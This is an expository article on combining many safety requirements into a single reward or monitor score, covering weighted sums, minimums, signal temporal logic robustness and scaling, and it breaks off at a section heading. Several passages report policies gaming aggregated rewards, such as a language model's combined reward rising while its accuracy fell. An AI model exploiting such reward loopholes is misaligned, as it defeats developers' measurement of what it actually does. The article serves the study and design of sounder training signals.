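# Combining many safety requirements into one training signal and the information lost

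## What it means to combine many requirements into one number

Reward aggregation, or scalarization, means combining several scores for a system's behaviour into one. Engineers who train robots and language models use it because the standard training methods maximize a single number. Engineers who monitor a running system use it because one number is easy to display and needs only one threshold. Each of the original scores measures a separate requirement, such as keeping away from people or answering in the format the user asked for. This requirement score, or margin, is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when it breaks it, and it is higher when the system meets the requirement by more. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines these scores, and it determines which failures are still visible in the result.

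### Policies, rewards and monitors

A policy is whatever determines what the system does next. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a map from each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. A language model is also a policy, because it maps a prompt to a probability distribution over outputs. A run is one attempt from start to finish, such as a single delivery for a robot or a single answer for a language model.

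A reward is a numerical score for what the policy did. In the textbook form, it depends on the state, the action and the next state, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Some rewards come from a program, such as one that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem. When nobody can write such a program, developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from people's comparisons between outputs to score new ones. Its scores can be wrong because they approximate preferences that nobody can write down in full.

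Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to increase the expected reward. The gradient lists how fast the expected reward rises with each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and training moves the parameters a small step in that direction many thousands of times.

A monitor checks measurements from a running system against a specification, but doesn't train anything. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) explain in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* that a monitor may have to return "unknown", as well as "met" or "broken", because the run is still going on. Many monitors also return a number that measures how far the system is from a violation.

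### Why training works from one number

Write θ for the parameters, τ for a run and R(τ) for its reward. The objective is the average reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)]. From it Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the update on which the whole family of policy-gradient methods builds:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at step t. The sum is the direction in which the parameters must move to make this run's actions more likely, and R(τ) multiplies it. A high reward moves the policy strongly towards those actions, and a negative reward moves it away from them. The formula accepts only one multiplier per run and applies it to every action, so if a car drives well overall but takes one corner badly, the reward also reinforces how it took that corner.

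Most later methods replace the raw reward with an advantage as the multiplier. The advantage is how much better an output scored than the others it is compared with, and some methods compute a separate one for each step. The multiplier is still a single number, whether it applies to a whole output or one step.

Requirements are combined into one number because maximising requires ranking outcomes, and lists of scores often can't be ranked, as when one answer is safer and another is more helpful. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) formulates training on N rewards as N simultaneous maximisation problems and notes that in general no single policy solves them all. The trade-offs have to be settled, and most systems settle them with the rule that combines the scores.

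Even simple training set-ups merge requirements into one number. The standard training loop in RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* combines the reward model's score with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial model.

### How many requirements there are

According to *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), a paper on hierarchical potential-based reward shaping for robots, more than 200 rules bear on a driving decision. The figure comes from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy. They estimated that about 200 rules, in about a dozen priority groups, would completely cover driving in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals. The company's production code had about 15 rules at the time, and nobody had yet built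 a system with 200.

Even a short list of requirements can contain conflicts. Berducci and colleagues describe a car that must lap a walled track under seven requirements, including a minimum speed and a comfortable steering angle. A car that always meets both of these will hit the wall at a tight bend.

In one baseline in *STAGE* (2026), a study of training language models on many preferences, a large judge model scores every answer on 15 criteria. The training code then averages the 15 scores into one, giving each a weight of 1/15.

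### A warehouse robot

The example used throughout is a robot that carries goods across a warehouse under four requirements: keep a safe distance from people, stay below the speed limit, keep the load level, and deliver on time. The example assumes that all four scores are already on a common scale from −1 to 1, where zero separates broken requirements from met ones. Getting them onto such a scale is a problem in itself. Three runs give the following scores.

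| Run | Distance from people | Speed | Load | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In run A the robot drove well under the speed limit, held the load almost perfectly level and arrived early, but it passed a worker too closely. In run B it came just as close to the worker, drove slightly too fast, let the load tilt a little past its limit and arrived late. In run C it met the requirements for distance, speed, tilt and arrival time, each by a small margin.

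The warehouse manager needs to respond differently to each run. After run A, the manager should fix how the robot gives way to people and leave everything else alone. Run B suggests a fault that affects the whole robot, perhaps a bad calibration. After run C, the robot can keep working, but somebody should check why the margins are so thin.

Run A matches run B on distance and beats it on the other three requirements, so nobody has a reason to prefer B. Choosing between A and C involves a trade-off, because C is better on distance and A is much better on the other three. That choice depends on whether good driving can make up for a near miss with a person, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Anyone who treats all four requirements as binding will accept only run C.

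### Many situations, one number

An aggregation rule takes a list of scores and returns a single value. If two or more of the scores can vary freely over a continuous range, no continuous formula can give every list its own value, so some different lists must get the same one. If each requirement is instead scored pass or fail and the rule counts the passes, four requirements have 16 possible patterns but only five possible counts. With 200 requirements, there are 2²⁰⁰ patterns and only 201 counts.

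Different sets of scores can have the same total, which Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call profile aliasing in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a mathematics task is scored for correctness, format and length. With equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format, [1, 0, 0], has the same total as a wrong answer in the right format, [0, 1, 0]. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that if scores are combined into a weighted sum before advantages are computed, the update depends only on the total and loses all information about how the scores traded off against each other.

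No later processing of the total can recover the lost information. A learner that sees thousands of outputs with their totals may infer part of it statistically, because the outputs differ, but the designer had already measured that information and discarded it.

Merging requirements into one number is harmless when nobody would act on the distinctions it removes, but it causes problems when the next decision depends on them. *SiLR* (2026) compares the two approaches directly, using a language-model agent that uses tools to bring a system out of a state with several violations. A gate accepts or refuses each step the agent proposes. The system recovered in 21 of 21 cases when the gate kept the violations separate, but in only 9 of 21 with the best gate that used a single number. The gap is large, though the sample is small. Collapsing the violations into one value could leave the agent on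 a plateau with some of them unresolved.

### Where the merging happens

A single system may combine scores in several places, although people usually think of the step that combines them across requirements. A designer who handles one step carefully can still lose the same information at another.

**Over time within a run.** The −0.2 for distance in run A is also a summary, since the robot was at some distance from somebody at every moment of the trip. Zhang and colleagues show what such a summary can hide, using a vehicle that must always stay below a speed of 10. A classic monitor tracks the best final score the run can still reach. That score falls below zero when the vehicle breaks the limit at time 20, reaches −5 at time 30, and stays there. The vehicle is back under the limit by time 35 and over it again from 40 to 45, but the operator sees −5 the whole time.

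The designer usually picks a formula to combine scores across requirements, but sometimes there is no formula to inspect. In another *STAGE* baseline, the judge model gives one overall grade from 1 to 5 for all 15 criteria, so it combines them internally and nobody sets the weights. Liang and colleagues object to combining rewards into one signal at all. They argue that conflicting preferences then compete within the same parameter update, which produces a compromise that serves each of them poorly.

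Training maximises an average across runs or prompts, and safety limits are often averages too. Suppose each answer gets a harm score, which is positive when the answer is unsafe, and the limit requires the average to be no higher than zero. Three answers with scores of −1, −1 and 1.5 meet that limit, even though one of them is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and reports it in practice. Under SafeRLHF, a method with an average limit, about a third of the samples in each batch were still unsafe. Only a few were unsafe at the end of training under a rival method that counts every negative score as zero, so that very safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones.

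Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to one prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. The advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071 whether the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so GRPO reinforces an answer that meets both requirements no more strongly than an answer that meets one.

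### Two kinds of loss

A combined number can rank outcomes wrongly. Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine functions that allowed this comparison gave the crash the higher score. In a sum, the progress from half a trip can outweigh the penalty for a collision. This may have gone unnoticed because of how the functions were built. All eight teams that described their process had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably.

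A combined reward can also misrank answers in the middle of the scale while ranking the best ones correctly. In the mathematics task of Yuan and colleagues, an answer gets one point each for correctness, format and length. An answer that meets all three requirements gets the highest total, but a wrong answer with the right format and length gets two points, while a correct answer that fails on both gets only one. Between steps 35 and 40 of one training run, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the policy had first found the wrong answers that score two points. Each of the three rewards measured something desirable, so the fault lay in how they were combined.

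The other failure occurs when a number ranks outcomes correctly but gives the learner or the operator too little to act on. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a reward model's accuracy from its reward variance. Accuracy is the share of output pairs that the model puts in the right order. Reward variance measures how far apart it scores the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. A model that gives every good answer 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 has perfect accuracy and almost no variance. They prove that the training time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a much less accurate one. The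 second proof assumes a simplified policy, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory.

The result is about reward models in general, but it also applies to aggregation because an aggregation rule produces such a reward. If a policy fixes a violation of one requirement and the combined score does not change, the fix adds no variance to the reward, so training cannot reinforce it. Rescaling the score does not help because it stretches existing differences and cannot create one between two outputs with the same score.

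A training score carries little information even before requirements are combined. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of compute-efficient fine-tuning, roughly estimates that training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supplies 320,000 bits if each answer yields one bit. Real-valued scores can carry somewhat more than one bit each, but the total is still small enough that losing part of the signal when requirements are merged matters.

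A person reading a score may also need to know what went wrong. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with the equation 2x + 5 = 13. One student writes 2x = 13 + 5, and another jumps straight to x = 3. Both steps get a score of 0.2. Both deserve a low score, so the ranking is fine, but a teacher would have to correct a different mistake in each.

The two failures need different remedies. More training on a wrong ranking makes the behaviour worse, but a correct signal that carries little information may still produce the right behaviour with more samples, and an operator can ask to see the separate scores. In the warehouse, a rule that places run A above run C has the ranking wrong for anyone who will not accept a near miss with a worker. A rule that gives A and B the same value does not reverse their ranking, but a robot that behaves as in run B then gains nothing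 by fixing its speed, load or lateness unless it also fixes its distance from people.

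## Writing each requirement as a score

Combining requirements starts with scoring each one, which means turning a sentence such as "keep away from people" into a formula that a computer can evaluate on a recording of the run. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a widely used language for such formulas. A signal is a quantity recorded over time, such as a robot's speed, and an STL formula describes how one or more signals must behave.

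In the original form of STL, a run either meets a requirement or breaks it. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, object that this treats very different runs alike. If the requirement is x ≤ c, a run where x exceeds c slightly and a run where x exceeds c enormously both count as violations. Robustness replaces this yes-or-no result with a number. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, worked out its rules for metric temporal logic, a closely related language, and Donzé and Maler restated them for STL.

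### The grammar and its scoring rules

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, which compares a measured quantity with a constant. Its score is the margin between the two, so the score for "speed < 10" is 10 minus the speed. Larger formulas combine smaller ones, and each way of combining them has its own scoring rule. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any two formulas, and [a, b] is a time window counted from the present.

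| Formula | Holds when | Score |
|---|---|---|
| predicate, f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) is zero or more now | f(x) now |
| not φ | φ fails | minus the score of φ |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the lower of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds | the higher of the two scores |
| always[a, b] φ | φ holds at every moment in the window | the lowest score of φ in the window |
| eventually[a, b] φ | φ holds at some moment in the window | the highest score of φ in the window |
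| φ until[a, b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment in the window, and φ holds up to then | see below |

"And" takes the minimum of its parts' scores because the whole requirement fails if any part fails, and "or" takes the maximum because one satisfied part is enough. "Always" applies "and" across every moment, and "eventually" does the same with "or". An if-then requirement needs no rule of its own, since "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ".

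To score "φ until ψ", each moment in the window gets a value, which is the lower of ψ's score at that moment and φ's lowest score from now to that moment. The overall score is the highest of these values. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), a software library for computing and differentiating robustness, uses this version for sampled data. Donzé and Maler leave out the last moment when they take φ's lowest score.

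### One formula by hand

Suppose the warehouse robot must always stay more than 0.5 m from people, and must come within 1 m of the drop-off point at some time between steps 2 and 4. In STL this is

always[0, 4] (person > 0.5) and eventually[2, 4] (drop-off < 1)

where "person" and "drop-off" are distances in metres. A five-step run gives these values:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
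| Distance to nearest person | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Margin (distance − 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distance to drop-off | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Margin (1 − distance) | −3.0 | −1.9 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The "always" part scores 0.3, the lowest margin in the second row. The "eventually" part scores 0.7, the highest drop-off margin from step 2 onwards. The "and" takes the lower of the two scores, so the run scores 0.3.

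The requirement could instead be "stay more than 0.5 m from people until you are within 1 m of the drop-off". If the robot counts as having arrived at step 3, the value is the lower of the smallest person margin so far, 0.6, and the drop-off margin, 0.4, which is 0.4. Counting the arrival at step 4 gives the lower of 0.3 and 0.7, which is 0.3. The earlier steps all give negative values because the robot is still too far from the drop-off. The best value, 0.4, is higher than before because the close pass at step 4 happened after the robot had arrived, when the requirement no longer applied.

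### Soundness, and robustness as a distance

These rules are sound, meaning that a run with a positive score meets the formula and a run with a negative score breaks it. Fainekos and Pappas prove this by working up from the predicates. A minimum is positive only if every part is positive, a maximum is positive only if at least one part is, and a minus sign switches the result between met and broken. A formula's score therefore has the right sign if the scores of its parts do.

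A score of exactly zero is ambiguous. "Speed < 10" and "speed ≤ 10" both score zero at a speed of 10, although that speed breaks the first requirement and meets the second. Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues explain in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic* that soundness matters in testing because a scoring rule that gives a positive score to some runs that break the requirement can hide the failures that testing is meant to find. They find this fault in one published scheme, which uses smoothed minimums.

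The size of the score also shows how much a run can change without changing the verdict. Fainekos and Pappas define a run's robustness degree as its distance from the nearest run with the opposite verdict, where the distance between two runs is their largest difference at any moment. In the five-step example, the score of 0.3 guarantees that the verdict stays the same as long as every distance changes by less than 0.3 m. A position sensor with an error of up to 0.2 m therefore can't have turned a failure into a pass.

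The computed score never overstates this distance, the amount of disturbance a run can take, but it may understate it. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal meets the requirement anywhere between −2 and 2, so its true distance from a violation is 2. But each half of the "or" has a margin of only 1, so the score is 1. In a more extreme case, "always at least 0 or at most 0" is true of every signal, yet a signal at 0 scores 0. When a formula contains only predicates, "and" and "always", the score of a run that meets it is exact. Many safety lists have this form, so robustness is a better measure for them than for formulas with many alternatives.

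Robustness also measures only disturbances to a signal's values, not to its timing. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must become positive at some time in a window. One is positive for most of the window, one has a single short spike, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same peak, so they get the same score, even though a small delay would make the last one fail.

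### The scale problem

So far every margin has been in metres. Now suppose the robot passes a person with 0.3 m to spare while driving 5 km/h below its speed limit. The minimum of 0.3 and 5 is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 if the speed margin falls from 5 to 1. If the engineers record distance in centimetres for the same drive, the margins become 30 and 5, and the minimum is now the speed margin.

The effect reverses when both requirements are broken. A robot that is 0.3 m too close and 5 km/h too fast scores −5, so the speed violation hides the distance violation. The sign is still correct, because changing units multiplies a margin by a positive number. A monitor that only reports whether the requirements are met is therefore unaffected, but any method that uses the size of the score can give wrong results. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues note in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order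 Logic* (2026) that a score combined from different units has no direct physical meaning, a limitation their own scoring rules inherit from STL.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, measured how much this harms falsification, the automated search for inputs that make a system break its specification. The search tries an input, simulates the system, computes the robustness and changes the input to lower it. It succeeds when the robustness becomes negative. Their opening example is a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin is in the thousands and the speed margin is in the tens, so the first can completely mask the second.

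They took 15 specifications of simulated car systems and multiplied one output, along with the matching constants in the specification, by various powers of ten, so each version required the same behaviour in different units. This gave 60 specifications, with 30 trials of each. They compared Breach, an established tool that uses ordinary robustness, with their own method, which never combines the margins. The table shows the average number of successful trials out of 30, over five versions of each requirement.

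| Quantity rescaled | Factor | Breach | Separate margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Vehicle speed | 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| Vehicle speed | 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| Vehicle speed | 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |
| Error in air-fuel ratio | 1 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Error in air-fuel ratio | 10 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Error in air-fuel ratio | 100 | 5.2 | 17.0 |
| Error in air-fuel ratio | 1,000 | 4.8 | 15.0 |

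In the first four rows, the car must keep both its speed and its engine speed below a limit. Changing only the units took Breach from almost certain success to almost certain failure. A third group of specifications was less sensitive, and Breach averaged between 15.4 and 30 successes on them.

The method with separate margins treats the choice of requirement as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best. In each round, the method picks one requirement and tries to lower only that requirement's margin. The reward is the fraction by which the search has reduced the margin so far. If a margin starts at 40 and falls to 10, the reward is 0.75, whatever unit the margin is measured in.

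The same results show that matching the scales may not help. Engine speed in this model is about ten times as large as vehicle speed, so an engineer might multiply vehicle speed by 10 to make them comparable. With that scaling, Breach's successes fell from 11.2 to 0.4. Zhang and colleagues found that the search was aimed at breaking the engine-speed limit, which no input could break. Multiplying vehicle speed by 0.01 probably helped because the minimum was then nearly always the vehicle-speed margin, and the vehicle-speed limit was the one the car could break. This is one requirement in one simulator, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that comparable numbers are enough.

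### Ways to rescale a margin

Engineers still need a common scale to combine margins. They usually divide each margin by a reference amount, and the choice of amount can change which requirement looks worst. The table shows the results of three invented but plausible choices for the same margins of 0.3 m and 5 km/h.

| Divide by | Distance score | Speed score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 5 | distance |
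| Known range (30 m, 10 km/h) | 0.01 | 0.5 | distance |
| Tolerance (0.1 m, 2 km/h) | 3 | 2.5 | speed |
| Observed spread (0.6 m, 2 km/h) | 0.5 | 2.5 | distance |

Chalupa and colleagues suggest normalising scores by known operating bounds. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls this kind of normalisation essential in practice. It gives the example of a robot whose position, between 0 and 10, must exceed 5, and whose battery level, between 0 and 100, must exceed 30. With the robot at position 6, the raw score is 1 for every whole-number battery level from 31 to 100. After division by the ranges, the position margin is 0.1, and the battery determines the score whenever its level is below 40. The method fails when the range has little to do with the danger. In a warehouse 30 m long, for example, only the last metre or two between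 robot and worker matters, so dividing by the warehouse's length gives every safe pass a distance score close to zero.

**Tolerance.** An engineer can instead divide each margin by the smallest change that matters, or by the sensor's error. The score still works as a distance, so a score of 2.5 means that every margin can shift by up to 2.5 tolerances without changing the verdict. But someone has to choose the tolerances, which act as hidden weights. An engineer who is especially worried about people might reduce the distance tolerance to 0.05 m. This doubles the distance score to 6 and makes distance less likely to be the minimum, so the stricter setting puts less emphasis on people until the robot has already come too close.

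**Observed spread.** Dividing the margin by its standard deviation over recent runs needs no expert judgement, but the scale changes as the system does. Once the robot learns to pass people at nearly the same distance every time, the spread might shrink from 0.6 m to 0.05 m. A margin of 0.3 m would then score 6 instead of 0.5, and small measurement errors would look like large changes in safety. Subtracting the average as well is worse, because it moves the zero point. Margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so a run that met the requirement now has a negative score, which makes the score unsound.

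Another option is to squash each margin into a fixed interval. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that keeps the sign and maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The signals in that work mostly stay between −3 and 3, so neither "x ≥ 10" nor "x ≥ 10,000,000" is likely to hold, but their raw scores differ by orders of magnitude. After squashing, both score almost −1. Squashing can also remove differences that matter, since margins of 5 and 20 both become almost 1. The score still depends on the choice of units, because a margin of 0.3 m becomes 0.29, while the same margin written as 30 cm becomes almost 1.

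Probability would be a more natural common unit. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022), which is mainly about traffic rules, proposes that a score should be sound, smooth, and rise with the probability of meeting the requirement. Being half a metre from a parked car would then score differently from being half a metre from a car turning towards you. However, the score depends on a model of how the vehicles will move, so it can be only as good as that model's predictions.

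### Requirements that resist scoring

Some requirements are either met or broken, with no margin, such as whether a load is strapped down or whether a language model's answer is in the requested file format. Donzé and Maler represent such facts as 1 and −1, which keeps the formula sound, but the size of these numbers doesn't measure anything. A met requirement with a score of 1 caps the minimum at 1, even if all the other margins are larger. If the strap is missing, the minimum is −1, and a distance violation of −0.2 doesn't affect it, even if that violation is more dangerous. Scoring a met requirement as plus infinity removes the cap, but the value for a broken one is still arbitrary.

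A yes/no score also gives a search or training method no indication of how to improve, because every failed attempt gets the same score. Sometimes the rule depends on a measured quantity, such as the tension in the strap, that can supply a margin. Timing can supply one too. Donzé and Maler define time robustness as how far events could shift earlier or later before the verdict changes. If a gate must be closed when the robot arrives and closes two seconds before that, the margin against closing late is two seconds. Margins in seconds and margins in metres then need a common scale.

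Other requirements can be measured but not written in STL. Chalupa and colleagues consider a signal that must settle after a disturbance. Within 10 time units, it must enter a band of ±0.5 around some value and stay there for 8 units. STL can't express this because the value isn't specified in advance. Their more expressive language can, and it takes the best score over all possible values and starting times. In their example, even the calmest 8-unit stretch after one disturbance varies by 1.25, so the signal strays up to 0.625 from the middle of its range and scores 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125.

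The hardest requirements to score are those that only a judge can assess, such as "the answer is respectful". Subtracting 0.5 from a judge model's confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.4, but this score isn't based on a distance, as robustness is. Fainekos and Pappas start from a distance between runs and measure how far away the nearest violation is. With a judge, adding the word "not" to an answer may lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.1, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it unchanged. The sign of a judge's score is also less trustworthy, because a judge can misjudge an answer without any measurement error. The score 10 minus speed is positive exactly when the speed is below 10, so its sign can be wrong only if the speed is measured incorrectly. Two judge scores of 0.4 on different criteria also may not mean the same thing, which becomes a serious problem with rubrics.

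## Adding the scores or taking the lowest one

The two simplest aggregation rules are the weighted sum and the minimum. A weighted sum multiplies each requirement score by a weight and adds the results. If the weights are equal and add up to 1, the weighted sum is the average. The minimum keeps the lowest score and drops the rest. The two rules give different answers for the three warehouse runs.

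| Run | Distance | Speed | Load | Delivery time | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.175 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average ranks run A first, although the robot came too close to a worker in run A and met every requirement in run C. The minimum ranks run C first, but it gives runs A and B the same score of −0.2, so a run with one violation scores no better than a run with four.

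### Compensation

In run A, the scores for speed, load and delivery time add up to 2.6, and the near miss subtracts only 0.2. Good scores on some requirements make up for a broken one, an effect called compensation. Even if the distance score fell to −1, the lowest possible score, the average would be 0.4, still four times run C's average.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes two faults of adding rewards. Several good scores can mask a very low one. The sum also increases as much when a satisfactory score improves as when an unacceptable score improves by the same amount. In the warehouse, raising the speed score from 0.9 to 1 adds as much to the sum as raising the distance score from −0.2 to −0.1.

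A policy in training tends to make whichever improvement is easier. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about rubrics for medical advice, where a sum can give a reminder to drink water as much credit as a correct decision about urgency. The reminder is very easy for a language model to include. In the paper's experiments, training on such a sum raised the rubric score while the answers became less appropriate.

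The designer could correct this by giving distance a larger weight. If the other three requirements share the remaining weight equally, distance needs about 72% of the total before run C scores higher than run A. For a smaller violation, with a distance score of −0.05, it needs about 84%. Only one requirement can have a weight that large, so the designer can't protect the load or the speed limit in the same way. Some good compromises also can't be reached with any choice of weights.

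Maura-Rivero and colleagues transform each score before adding it. With the settings that worked best for them, a negative score counts double and a positive score s counts as ln(1 + s), so each further increase in a positive score adds less to the total. Applying this to all four warehouse scores gives run A an average of 0.37 and run C an average of 0.10. Run C would have the higher average only if negative scores were multiplied by more than about 7.5. The transformation makes it harder for high scores to offset negative ones, but they still can because the scores are added.

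Whether it is a fault for high scores to make up for low ones depends on what the scores represent. *Computing improved optimal solutions to max-min flexible constraint satisfaction problems* (Dubois and Fortemps, 1999) distinguishes constraints from goals. One fully violated constraint makes a plan infeasible whatever its other merits, while people often accept trade-offs between goals. For example, it is reasonable to arrive a minute late to keep the load steadier, but not to brush past a worker to arrive a minute early.

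### When a weighted sum still gives a veto

A weighted sum can block a run if the pass mark is high enough. Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1, a broken requirement scores 0, and the weights add up to 1. Let τ now stand for the pass mark, the lowest total that gets a run accepted. If a run breaks requirement i and is perfect on everything else, its total is the sum of the other weights, which is 1 − wᵢ. Requirement i has a veto exactly when even this best case falls short:

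1 − wᵢ < τ, or equivalently wᵢ > 1 − τ

With 20 equal weights, a run that breaks one requirement can still score 0.95, so the pass mark τ must exceed 0.95 to reject it. A pass mark of 0.9 accepts a run that breaks two of the 20. With 200 equal weights, τ would have to exceed 0.995. The pass mark also limits how many requirements can have a veto, since each needs a weight above 1 − τ. At a pass mark of 0.8, at most four can.

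The same condition appears in the theory of voting. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) defines a weighted game as one in which a group of voters wins if their weights add up to at least a quota. A voter has a veto if they belong to every winning group. The UN Security Council needs nine of 15 votes and no objection from any of its five permanent members. Giving each permanent member a weight of 7 and each other member a weight of 1, with a quota of 39, reproduces this rule, because without one permanent member the remaining weights add up to only 38.

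Some acceptance rules cannot be written as a weighted sum with a threshold τ, whatever the weights. Suppose a robot may run only if at least one of its two brakes and at least one of its two distance sensors work. The sum must reach τ when only brake 1 and sensor 1 work, and when only brake 2 and sensor 2 work, so the four weights must total at least 2τ. But the sum must stay below τ when only the two brakes work, and when only the two sensors work, so the same weights must total less than 2τ.

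Partial credit weakens a veto. If a broken requirement scores b instead of 0, breaking it lowers the total by only wᵢ(1 − b), and the veto holds only if this drop exceeds 1 − τ. Judge models often give partial credit unintentionally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a judge can correctly separate met from unmet criteria and still leave a much wider score gap on some criteria than on others, so equal weights don't have equal effects. If a judge gives 0.7 to answers that break a criterion and 1 to answers that meet it, the pass mark with 20 equal weights must exceed 0.985 instead of 0.95.

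No pass mark on the average score can accept warehouse run C and reject run A. Adding 1 to each score and halving the result puts the scores on a 0-to-1 scale, where A averages 0.8 and C averages 0.55. Training usually has no pass mark anyway, since any increase in the total counts as an improvement.

### Shadowing

The minimum is sound and allows no compensation. Dubois and Fortemps compare it to a veto, because one very low score rejects an outcome however high the other scores are. They also point out that listing a requirement twice doesn't change the minimum. In an average, the duplicate doubles that requirement's weight, which is a risk in a long rubric with overlapping criteria.

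When the combined score is the minimum, some improvements don't change it. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this shadowing in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. A robot that improves from run B to run A, for instance, gets rid of three violations, but its minimum stays at −0.2.

The average of four scores has a gradient of 1/4 with respect to each score, so raising any of them raises the average. The minimum has a gradient of 1 with respect to the lowest score and 0 with respect to the others. When several scores tie for lowest, raising just one of them doesn't change the minimum. Varnai and Dimarogonas want a rule for "and" to have several formal properties, including shadow-lifting, which means that raising any one of several equal scores raises the result.

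They argue that shadowing makes it harder for a learner to find improvements by exploring. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much harder. If all the scores start equal, and a random change to the policy is equally likely to raise or lower each one independently, the minimum rises only when every score rises. The chance of that is 1 in 16 for four requirements and 1 in 32,768 for 15, while the average rises about half the time. Real scores tend to move together or against each other, so the true odds will differ.

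Shadowing also hides deterioration in the other scores. If a robot behaves as in run A, its speed, load and delivery scores can all fall to −0.2 without lowering the combined score. Four scores of −0.19 even have a higher minimum than run A, so the rule ranks four violations above one if each of the four is slightly milder.

Shadowing doesn't matter much when one requirement is clearly the worst and the policy can improve it. In run A, distance needs work, and the minimum rewards improving it. Shadowing is harmful when several requirements are equally bad, or when the policy can't improve the worst one.

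Taking the minimum over time adds to the problem. If a run has four requirements and 1,000 time steps, usually only one of its 4,000 scores determines the result. *SparseMax-dSTL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as robustness that "depends on one operand at one time". *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) calls sensitivity to a single critical moment "locality". It uses "masking" for cases where the satisfied parts of a formula suppress the gradient from violated parts, and it reports both faults in common smooth approximations of the minimum too.

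Averaging over time gives every moment some influence, but it again lets high scores compensate for low ones. Damera and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that must stay out of a zone where a person reaches until it has picked up a part. The arm's margin from the zone is 0.25 at three time steps as it approaches, −0.02 at three steps inside the zone, and 0.04 at three steps while it waits. The minimum is −0.02, which correctly indicates a violation, but the average is 0.09, which is positive and hides it.

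### The drowning effect and leximin

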